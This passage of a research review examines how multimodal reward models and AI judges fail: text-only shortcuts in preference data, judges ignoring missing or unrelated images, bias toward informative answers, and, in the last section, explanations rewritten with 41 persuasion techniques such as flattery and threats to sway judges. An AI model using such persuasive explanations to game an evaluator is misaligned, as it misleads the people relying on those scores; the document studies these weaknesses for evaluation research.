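The labels may explain this. The general pairs come from VLFeedback, where GPT-4V rated the answers, and from WildVision, where users voted. People checked the labels afterwards, but many of these pairs still require judging which answer is more useful. A reward model trained on similar preferences can learn what such raters like, while being better at mathematics gives a model no particular advantage on these pairs.

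Multimodal RewardBench separates preference labels from correctness labels, and strong and weak judges score much closer together on preference. GPT-4o scored 69.0% and Llama-3.2-90B 68.4% on preference, compared with 87.2% and 77.1% on visual question answering. An average over both domains hides this difference, and a judge with a higher average may only agree more often with the annotators' taste.

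In early trials by Yasunaga and colleagues, all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% after they were told to focus on major errors and omissions. The final labels follow the majority vote.

### The same pairs in 25 languages

For *Lost in Translation*, Laskar and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and answers in VL-RewardBench from English into 24 languages, leaving the images and labels unchanged. The translated pairs and questions about charts together form MM-JudgeBench, which has more than 60,000 pairs.

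In one example, two answers describe a dog tied to a bench, and one invents an inscription on the bench. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected the invented inscription, but in French it preferred the answer that included it as more detailed and praised that answer for correctly identifying the inscription.

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language, scoring 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Many open models did worst in Kazakh. InternVL-3.5-14B scored 62.0% in English and 53.3% in Kazakh, and Gemma-3-27B scored 50.2% in English and 40.1% in Kazakh.

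Translation errors could account for some of the differences between languages. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 58.1% when a weaker Gemini model did the translations. Laskar and colleagues argue that the language differences are real because the ranking of the Qwen judges stayed the same, but poor translations could lower every judge's score without changing the ranking. GPT-5's high score in Kazakh is better evidence, because it suggests that the translated pairs still contain the information needed to judge them.

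Average accuracy doesn't show how much a model's judgments depend on the order of the answers. In the same experiments, Laskar and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and measured how much accuracy changed. Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B had nearly identical average accuracies, 61.9% and 62.2%, but reversing the answers changed the smaller model's accuracy by 36.4 points and the larger one's by 2.5.

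The chart questions are less informative about accuracy because they had no human preference labels. GPT-5 labeled them instead, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-5. In a sample of 300, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5's choice 93.5% of the time.

### Whose judgement counts as correct

Agreement with human labels also depends on who supplied the labels. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Voir Dire, a test built from 626 generated images of food, clothing and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. Five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China answered an evaluative question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Such judgments can differ by culture. For instance, Americans often associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see convenience stores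 as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

Annotators mostly agreed with others in their own group, with reliability scores of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the two groups was −0.12. They agreed about which culture an image showed, so their disagreement was about how to evaluate it.

Lee and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models' ratings were 1.37 points away from the American consensus and 1.03 from the Chinese one. For images of Chinese subjects, the distances were 1.83 and 0.94. Models built in the United States were also closer to the Chinese consensus, though by a slightly smaller margin than Chinese models.

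Much of this lean comes from high scoring. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images that Americans rated that low, so their scores were closer to those of whichever group was more lenient, usually the Chinese group on the disputed Chinese images. Telling a model to answer as an American helped somewhat, but on these images five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese consensus. Showing the models examples of human ratings made the lean worse.

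The team deliberately included images that divide the two groups and used only ten annotators, so the size of the gap doesn't generalize to ordinary test sets. Culture doesn't change the answers to factual questions, such as how many cars a train has, so the result matters most for preference pairs, where a judge can lose accuracy on one group's labels by matching the other's.

### Does a higher score mean a more useful judge?

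The best evidence that a judge's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness comes from *VL-RewardBench*. Two models each wrote eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question, and six judges chose among them. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with how much their choices improved each model's MMMU-Pro accuracy (0.946 for one model and 0.914 for the other). With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

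The correlation of 0.914 is based on only six judges, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. The two tests also share a source, since some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. A judge that can solve the problems itself will do well on both tests, but that is weak evidence of how well it would choose between two descriptions of a photograph.

Improvements on VL-RewardBench often don't carry over to other tests. Chen, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 142,000 public preference pairs. Accuracy rose by 5.7 to 32.6 points on VL-RewardBench, but the change on Multimodal RewardBench without the safety pairs ranged from −0.3 to +5.3 points. The model that gained 32.6 points, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, fell from 45.7% to 44.1% on the team's own test, M-JudgeBench.

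R1-Reward scored only 44.5% on M-JudgeBench, partly because many of the test's pairs set a bare correct answer against a long, wrong explanation. R1-Reward chose the correct answer in 5.9% of those pairs, and even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in only 23.3%.

Shared data may explain part of the high scores on VL-RewardBench. Four of R1-Reward's training datasets (VLFeedback, WildVision, POVID and RLAIF-V) also supplied pairs for the benchmark. Chen, Yao and colleagues removed questions that appeared in both their training data and the benchmark, but their models could still learn patterns from the same annotators and labelling methods.

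A reward model's judging accuracy looks only weakly linked to the results of training with it. Chen, Huang and colleagues had seven reward models label preference pairs, then used each set of labels to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO. The table shows four of the seven models, and higher is better in every column.

| Reward model used for labels | VL-RewardBench macro (%) | LLaVA-Bench | WildVision | MMHal-Bench |
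|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before DPO | | 90.3 | 54.9 | 3.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.0 | 101.4 | 67.1 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.6 | 101.4 | 67.8 | 4.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.8 | 101.8 | 68.3 | 4.2 |
| VL-MDR | 71.8 | 101.9 | 68.3 | 4.2 |

A difference of 21 points in judging accuracy changed the WildVision score by only 1.2 points, while DPO with any of these labels raised it by at least 12. The most likely reason is that VL-RewardBench consists mostly of unusually hard pairs, and a judge that gets half of those wrong may still label most ordinary pairs correctly. Another possible reason is that the three outcome tests can't detect the remaining differences. Without a run on random labels, there is no way to tell how much the labels mattered.

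In this experiment, the reward models labelled a fixed set of answers before training began. A small difference in accuracy could matter much more in reinforcement learning, where the answers change as the policy changes.

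## Whether trained reward models use the image

A reward model can pick the better answer without using the image if the wording reveals which answer is better. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained and tested reward models without images to find out how often this happens. Accuracy hardly changed on pairs like those in the training data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

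These reward models were discriminative and wrote no rationales. Li and colleagues built them by adding a scalar head to InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and training each with the Bradley-Terry loss on one of three preference datasets. VLFeedback contains GPT-4V's ratings of other models' answers, and RLHF-V contains answers that human annotators corrected. POVID's developers made its rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones.

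The team tested each model on held-out pairs from all three datasets. They also trained a text-only model on each dataset and tested it on the same dataset without images. The last column shows the results for these text-only models.

| Training data | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) | Same dataset, no images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 85.4 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 99.5 |
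| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset each was trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID judged every POVID pair correctly but did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V.

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on the familiar dataset. Models trained with images scored 2.8 points lower when tested without them. They had probably learned to use the images a little, though being tested on inputs unlike their training data may also have lowered their scores.

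The RLHF-V result is the most surprising because a text-only model still chose correctly 85.5% of the time, even though RLHF-V's developers had designed the corrections to keep shallow cues from revealing the label.

A high text-only score doesn't always indicate a fault, since VLFeedback's labels partly reflect helpfulness, which a model can often judge from the text. But a model that had learned to recognize helpful answers should also do well on other datasets, and the text-only models did poorly on them.

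The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference between datasets. A model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, almost the same as the 79.3% it averaged when trained on all 79,000.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' errors on unfamiliar data came from text-only shortcuts, which are patterns in the wording that predict the preferred answer without the image. They used the text-only model to split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it judged correctly and the pairs it got wrong. They then measured the ordinary reward model, which sees the images, on both parts:

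Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD) = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

Suppose the text-only model gets 60 of 100 pairs right. The ordinary model judges 51 of those 60 correctly (85%), but only 18 of the other 40 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, and its SFD is 85 − 45 = 40 points. If the ordinary model relied only on the image, it should do about equally well on both groups.

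Across the six combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The ordinary models therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as models trained without images.

Wrong labels can also raise SFD, because both models will seem to fail on them. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the text-only model picks the truly better answer 60% of the time. A perfect judge would then match the label on 93% of the pairs that the text-only model gets "right" and 86% of those it gets "wrong", giving an SFD of 7. Wrong labels might therefore explain much of the lowest figure, but not an average of 39.5.

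### Where the shortcuts come from

Answer length is the most obvious cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A model that learns from POVID to prefer short answers will often be wrong on RLHF-V, which may help explain why the POVID-trained model scores 47.8% there.

Answer length explains only part of the text-only models' accuracy. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the longer answer was preferred half the time, the models' accuracy fell only slightly.

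POVID has a subtler cue, which is that the false details often describe things the question didn't ask about. A model can therefore learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. For the train photograph, a rejected answer made this way might mention a passenger waving from a window, and a judge could reject it for the extra detail without looking for a passenger. In one POVID example, the team slightly reworded both answers, and the models with and without images then both failed to prefer the correct one.

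Text is also easier to learn from than pixels. An image contains many shapes, textures and background details, few of which matter to a given pair, while a telltale phrase appears directly in the answer. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing each image into more sub-images, which gives the model finer visual detail. Accuracy on unfamiliar data generally improved, except for the model trained on VLFeedback, which already did fairly well. But raising the limit from 6 to 12 sub-images barely reduced SFD.

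A benchmark score may not show what a reward model has learned from its training pairs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two small scoring heads on the same frozen vision-language model to prefer original captions over altered ones, using a separate half of the altered captions for each head. The heads tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

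### Training on the pairs that text can't settle

Li, Wen and colleagues turned the text-only model into a remedy. During training, they run two reward models that start from the same weights, one with the images and one without. Each pair's loss in the main model is then multiplied by

weight = L_text / (L_image + L_text),

where L_text and L_image are the two models' losses on that pair. The weight is high when the text-only model fails and the main model succeeds.

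Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.3 on each of two pairs. On the train pair, the wording gives no clue and the text-only model has a loss of 1.2, so the weight is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. On the other pair, a telltale phrase reduces the text-only loss to 0.1, so the weight is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The train pair counts about three times as much.

This formula also limits the harm from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, both models tend to have a high loss, which gives a weight of about 0.5 instead of close to 1. Selecting the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong would collect many wrong labels, much as selecting a judge's own errors does.

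The team calls this shortcut-aware training. It raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. The gain on unfamiliar data grew with model size, from 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. The text-only model is needed only during training, so the finished judge takes no more computation to run.

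The shortcut-aware reward models were also better at choosing answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the picks. On three benchmarks and with all three training sets, the shortcut-aware model's choices scored higher than the ordinary model's. Selecting with an ordinary model sometimes gave lower scores than not selecting at all. On LLaVA-Bench, answers chosen by the ordinary POVID model scored 69.6, compared with 73.3 with no selection and 73.8 for the shortcut-aware version.

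### Blank and shuffled medical images

Li and colleagues' results don't show how training a judge to reason through reinforcement learning affects its use of the image. Rewarding correct verdicts could teach the judge to examine the image more carefully or to exploit the wording more effectively. The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than judge answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of R1-Reward, on medical questions. One had no medical training. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. All three answered the same 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, with the real image, a blank grey image and a shuffled image (one from another question). Image sensitivity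 is the share of answers that changed when the shuffled image replaced the real one.

| Version | Real image (%) | Blank image (%) | Shuffled image (%) | Image sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Text-only training | 56.2 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Image-text training | 58.8 | 46.3 | 48.8 | 39.8 |

Training with images gave the highest accuracy but the lowest image sensitivity. The pattern was clearest on PMC-VQA, which supplied the image-text model's training questions. With a shuffled image, accuracy there fell from 50% to 25% for the base model, but only from 57% to 44% for the image-text model.

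Zafar and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that 60.2% of the image-text model's answers ignore the image entirely, because a question such as "Is the liver normal?" can have the same correct answer for two different scans. If half the scans were normal, a model that read every one perfectly would change its answer only about half the time when given a different scan. The drop in sensitivity from the base model is better evidence that the image-text model relies less on the image. However, replacing the real image with a blank one lowered the base model's score by 13.0 points and the image-text model's by 12.5, so correct answers depended on the image about as much in both models.

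The models' written reasoning did not reliably show whether they used the image. When the image-text model's reasoning described something visual, its answer stayed the same with a shuffled image 60.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the base model. In one example, the text-only model was given a chest X-ray and asked about the liver. It said that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal.

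*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, found that neither kind of reinforcement learning significantly improved accuracy over the base model. With no image, the image-text model still scored 54.8%, only 4 points below its score with real images, while the base model fell to 34.5%. But the base model scored 9 points higher with a blank image than with none, so some of its drop may come from confusion about the missing input.

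The two papers report the same accuracies but describe the shuffled images differently. According to the follow-up, the real image was cut into patches, which were then rearranged. If so, an unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the model ignored the image, because patches preserve colour and texture.

The follow-up also added 0.5 to the reward whenever the model changed its answer after the image was swapped for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the base model's, although the training and test data overlapped. But the reward didn't make the model more responsive to shuffled images. It kept the same answer for 69.8% of them, compared with 51.8% for the base model.

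### When the training task requires the image

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) better explains when reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems, using either the real diagrams or plain grey images, and tested both versions with real diagrams. Accuracy rose by 23.8 points after training with diagrams and by 12.5 points after training with grey images. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

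These gains nearly vanished when the team removed the images at test time. A model can therefore need the image to answer a question even though it learned nothing about images during training. This may partly explain why *BaseReward* and *Flex-Judge* (2025) both report that text-only data are useful for training judges.

Ye and colleagues then designed a task that the model couldn't solve without the image. Each image was a chart of labelled points, and a typical question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. After training with the same kind of reward for correct answers and format, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on charts with more points than any in training. In a shorter comparison, training with grey images produced essentially no gain.

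In another version, the team kept the images but added captions from which the model could work out the answer. The model still earned nearly the full reward during training, but it gained only 12.0 points when tested with the image alone, compared with 32.3 for the version trained without captions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) also reports that GRPO improved accuracy when the training questions required the image, and that the gains carried over to questions from other sources.

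Preference pairs probably resemble the captioned charts, because the text in the prompt can reveal the label. The choice of pairs may therefore matter more than whether the model is trained with reinforcement learning or the Bradley-Terry loss. Running the judge on each pair with and without the image before training could show how much the pairs require the image.

More training can improve one skill and weaken another. Ye and colleagues trained the smaller model, including its image encoder, on real geometry diagrams for 400 steps. Its geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on a separate test of locating named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. A judge's benchmark accuracy could likewise rise while its ability to locate details in an image declines.

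### Visual forgetting in long rationales

Even a model that begins by examining the image may rely on it less as it writes. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* calls this visual forgetting. When three reasoning models were interrupted at different points and asked for an immediate answer, accuracy at first rose with longer reasoning, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks with demanding images, final accuracy was more than 2 points below its peak.

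GPT-5 classified the errors of Vision-R1, one of the three models, and attributed 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. For about 59% of the misreadings, or 32% of all errors, the model would have given the right answer if stopped earlier. But this figure counts a right answer at any of several stopping points, so, like the "any correct" figure for R1-Reward, it includes some lucky guesses. The developers call it a loose measure.

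In an example from a mathematics benchmark, the share of the model's attention on the image fell almost to zero as it wrote. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) found a similar decline in another model, which depended less on the image by the midpoint of its reasoning. Some decline is natural because the model has more text to attend to as it writes, and it may already have written down what it needs from the image.

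Inserting the image again at four points in the reasoning raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is better evidence that forgetting does harm. The developers also trained a model with a reward for telling true statements about the image from false ones partway through its reasoning, with more weight on later statements. To stop the model from earning this reward with trivially short reasoning, they gave it only when the final answer was right. The trained model averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for Vision-R1.

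A judge could be more prone to forgetting the image than a model that answers questions, since it reads two complete answers before writing anything. *MJ1* predicts that the problem will be worst when a judge has to compare several images. But there is little sign that rationales harm perception overall in the judges discussed so far. UnifiedReward-Think's rationales helped most with hallucination, and reinforcement learning made R1-Reward's responses shorter. A judge that describes the image first could also refer back to that description.

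### Removing the image from a judge

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested judges directly. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the real image, then again with a black image or an unrelated one. The measure is the share of the possible reduction that the judge actually made:

(original score − new score) / (original score − 1),

with any increase counted as zero. A drop from 8 to 6 gives 2/7, or 29%. A judge that relied on the image should come close to 100%.

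LLaVA-Critic-7B, which learned to judge by imitation, lowered its scores by only 23.8% of the possible amount when the image was black and 45.2% when it was unrelated. For the 72-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.7% and 25.0%. When Lee and colleagues let the smaller model abstain, it did so in only 6.5% of cases, even though a judge arguably has no sensible score to give when the image is missing.

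Six of the models appear both with and without reasoning, which gives some idea of whether it helps.

| Judge | Black image, no reasoning (%) | Black image, reasoning (%) | Unrelated image, no reasoning (%) | Unrelated image, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.9 | 68.0 | 97.3 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.5 | 55.6 | 86.2 | 90.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
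| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.3 | 39.1 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 23.7 | 29.3 | 64.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 17.7 | 62.2 | 52.9 |

Five of the six judges penalised a black image more heavily with reasoning than without it, but only two penalised an unrelated image more heavily. Reasoning seems to help judges notice a missing image more than it helps them check an answer against the image. The two Qwen models did much worse with unrelated images when reasoning, but their reasoning versions were trained separately, so other training differences could be responsible. These judges were general models prompted to judge, and an answer's wording can mislead such judges in other ways too.

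Some specialised judges depend on the image. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes a judge that checks each step of a solution against structured facts about the image. Removing the image but keeping the facts lowered its score by 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, and removing both lowered it by 19.2. But this judge was designed to verify visual claims, so the result is weak evidence about judges rewarded only for their verdicts.

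Lee and colleagues' test includes neither R1-Reward nor UnifiedReward-Think, and no image-removal results seem to be available for either. Such results would be useful for R1-Reward because its training data include POVID, where a text-only model can identify the preferred answer 99.5% of the time. POVID also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench, and R1-Reward's largest gain from reinforcement learning was in that benchmark's hallucination category. Some of that gain could therefore come from recognising how POVID's false details are worded. Running R1-Reward on the POVID pairs in VL-RewardBench without the images, before and after reinforcement learning, would show how much of the gain does.

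## What judges do when the text and the image disagree

Suppose a judge receives the train photograph, which shows four cars, and a response that describes six. The judge can miscount the cars, or it can count four when asked directly and still score the response as highly as a correct one. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls both errors perceptual judgment bias and measures how often each occurs. A better image encoder might reduce miscounting, but it would do little for a judge that already counts correctly.

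### Misreading the image or following the response

Park and colleagues say that a judge makes a perceptual judgment error when

score(response that contradicts the image) ≥ score(correct response).

A tie counts as an error, so a judge that gives 7 out of 10 to both the four-car answer and the six-car answer has failed.

The test uses questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human judgements on 14 vision-language tasks. Each pair contains a correct response and a version with plausible reasoning but a false visual detail, such as a wrong colour, count or position. When a judge failed to prefer the correct response, the team checked whether the judge could itself answer the question about the image. They attributed the error to perception if it couldn't, and otherwise concluded that the judge had followed the incorrect text despite seeing the image correctly.

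| Judge | Ranked correctly (%) | Misread the image (%) | Saw correctly but followed the response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| Flex-Judge, 7B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| Perception-Judge, 7B | 85.7 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

Flex-Judge is an earlier trained judge, and Perception-Judge is a version of it that Park and colleagues trained further to reduce these errors. For all three judges, more than half of the errors are in the last column.

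Answering the question is only a rough test of perception, though. If the question is about the colour of the train and the false detail is the number of cars, a judge can miscount the cars and still answer correctly. That would make the last column too high. On a mathematics problem, a judge can read the diagram correctly and then make a mistake in the calculation, which would make the "misread" column too high.

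In another comparison, the team damaged both the visual detail and the reasoning in the false response. The untrained judges then picked the correct response more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy was over 10% lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A judge can reject a badly reasoned response without looking at the image, so a benchmark full of wrong answers like these will overstate how well judges check images.

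### An unrelated picture of elephants

MM-JudgeBias, the benchmark Lee and colleagues used for their black-image tests, also contains conflicts that should be obvious, unlike a single wrong detail, which is easy to miss. It alters the question, the image or both in nine ways, with about 200 examples of each (1,804 in total), and always leaves the response unchanged.

Five of the alterations remove or contradict something the judge needs, so the score should fall. These cases use the same metric as the black-image tests, Bias-Deviation, which is the judge's reduction in score as a share of the largest possible reduction. The table gives the averages over all the judges.

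| What the judge receives with the response | Bias-Deviation (%) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated question, original image | 97.6 |
| No question, black image | 54.7 |
| Original question, unrelated image | 51.6 |
| No question, original image | 31.7 |
| Original question, black image | 28.7 |

Judges almost always notice when a response doesn't fit the question, which they can check by comparing two texts. When the response doesn't fit the image, they lower its score by only about half the possible amount.

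In one example, the image is a financial report, and the question asks for the sum of two amounts in a note and whether it matches the total budget. The response adds $55,140 and $3,750 to get $58,890 and says that this matches. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, wrote that the image "shows elephants in water and does not contain any financial data". It also wrote that this did not affect the task, and praised the response for identifying the amounts correctly. The addition is right, but nothing in the judge's input showed that these were the right amounts to add.

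That judge did describe the image it was given. In another example, GPT-5.1 scored a response to a question asking for the sum of numbers along a spiral. It gave the response 10 out of 10 both with the drawing and with a black image in its place. Even with the black image, it wrote that the response was right about the numbers "from the spiral in the image".

The other four alterations should leave the score alone. Lee and colleagues add a caption to the question, attach an unrelated image to a text-only question, change the image's appearance, or print words from the question on it. For these they use Bias-Conformity:

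1 − |original score − new score| / (largest change possible from the original score).

If a score rises from 5 to 8 on the 10-point scale, it has changed by 3 out of a possible 5, so Bias-Conformity is 1 − 3/5 = 40%.

A judge that gives every response the same score would get 100% on Bias-Conformity, so the metric means little without Bias-Deviation. LLaVA-Critic-72B has the highest average Bias-Conformity of all the judges, at 94.3%, but it also barely reacts to black or unrelated images. Some of the changes in appearance mirror the image or turn it upside down, which can make a correct statement about left and right false, and a judge is then correct to lower its score.

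The added captions show that text in the question can also override the image. One response described a patterned travel bag as a laptop bag. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the response 5 out of 10, objecting that the bag in the picture looked too large for a laptop bag. After Lee and colleagues added a caption that mentioned the bag's "flat, rectangular shape", the judge called the laptop a reasonable inference and cited the caption's wording as its reason.

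Lee and colleagues allowed three judges to abstain, to test whether judges score these cases highly only because they have to give some score. GPT-5 mini abstained in 87.3% of cases with neither a question nor an image, so it does seem to have scored those cases only because it had to. But it abstained in only 8.8% of cases with a black image and 4.0% with an unrelated one.

A more demanding prompt helped somewhat by making the judge pay more attention to the image, but it made other parts of its judgement worse. The judge had to set out its criteria, inspect the question, image and response in turn, and then combine its findings. GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation rose from 11.1% to 37.2% for black images and from 18.3% to 39.9% for unrelated ones, but fell from 99.5% to 85.2% for unrelated questions. Its average Bias-Conformity also fell, from 91.6% to 88.9%.

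### The pull of the more informative answer

The response about the financial report was clear, specific and internally consistent, all of which a judge can recognise without the image. Common judging prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria, and only accuracy requires looking at the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* argues that judges give the other criteria too much weight and calls this informativeness bias.

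In its main example, the question is what a park is called. Answer A is that the image doesn't show the name. Answer B gives a name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chooses B, but when asked the question directly, the same model answers that the image doesn't show the name. Park and colleagues describe this pattern as following the response.

To measure the bias, the team had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs:

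informativeness bias = accuracy where people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy where they preferred the less informative one.

On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% of the others. The difference, 59.0 points, measures its bias toward more informative answers. The bias was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-90B and 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

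Overall accuracy shows little of this because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs. A rule that always chose the more informative answer would therefore score 68% without using the image, slightly more than GPT-4o's 66.5% with it. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.0 point on this benchmark and 3.2 points on VL-RewardBench.

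Some of the 59 points may have other causes. GPT-4o both labelled the answers as more or less informative and judged them, so its preferences in text affect both the labels and the judgments, though the results for Llama and Gemini suggest that this is not the main cause. People also sometimes prefer a shorter answer because it is to the point, so a judge that picks the longer one hasn't necessarily missed something in the image.

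Length accounts for only part of the bias. When the team kept only pairs with answers of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Telling a judge to ignore length, a common remedy, would therefore leave most of the bias.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

These judges can often answer the question themselves, so the team tried to fix the problem by having GPT-4o answer first and then compare both candidates with its own answer. GPT-4o chose the less informative answer more often when that was the right choice, but it also began to reject true details because its own answer hadn't mentioned them. In one case it rejected an answer for correctly describing where a sign was.

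The team's own method, BIRCH, starts from the candidates instead:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support. In the paper's example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the image doesn't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

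For the train, the anchor should mention four cars along with the potted plants and the park, so Answer A would conflict with it only on the count. Neither answer would lose credit for mentioning the plants.

| GPT-4o's method | All pairs (%) | More informative answer preferred (%) | Less informative answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Answering the question first | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
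| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

BIRCH improved all eight judges in the study on both benchmarks, though some gained more than others. GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, while LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 44.8% to 47.3%. The team had corrected labelling errors in both benchmarks by hand, so these figures aren't comparable with scores from other papers. Captioning the image first, a simpler alternative, made GPT-4o slightly less accurate, probably because a general caption omits the details that distinguish the answers.

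A judge that misreads the image will write its mistake into the anchor. If it miscounts the cars as six, it will change the four in Answer B to six and then prefer Answer A. GPT-5's correctness ratings fit this explanation. The original answers averaged about 3.1 and 3.2, while anchors averaged 4.4 when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them and 3.7 when LLaVA-1.5-13B did.

Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, which is worse than guessing. The judge sometimes picked the richer, false answer even when the anchor was accurate. BIRCH also roughly doubled the time per pair for one 8-billion-parameter judge, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

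### When a response explains itself

Many of the responses that reward models score now include reasoning, so a wrong answer comes with more text arguing for it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this text by keeping the image, question and answer fixed and changing the explanation.

Their main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then rated each answer without a reference answer, on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The team counted the lower two ratings as rejection.

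The judges saw each answer both on its own and with different kinds of explanation, typically 80 to 100 words long. Some explanations were plain justifications, and others were the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer. The team also had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite that reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
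|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning produced with the answer | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

Even with no explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Adding any of the explanations made them accept even more, an effect that Cai and colleagues call plausibility capture. Explanations written to persuade did not raise acceptance more than plain justifications did.

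Explanations also made judges accept more right answers. The judges might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more likely to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate these two effects.

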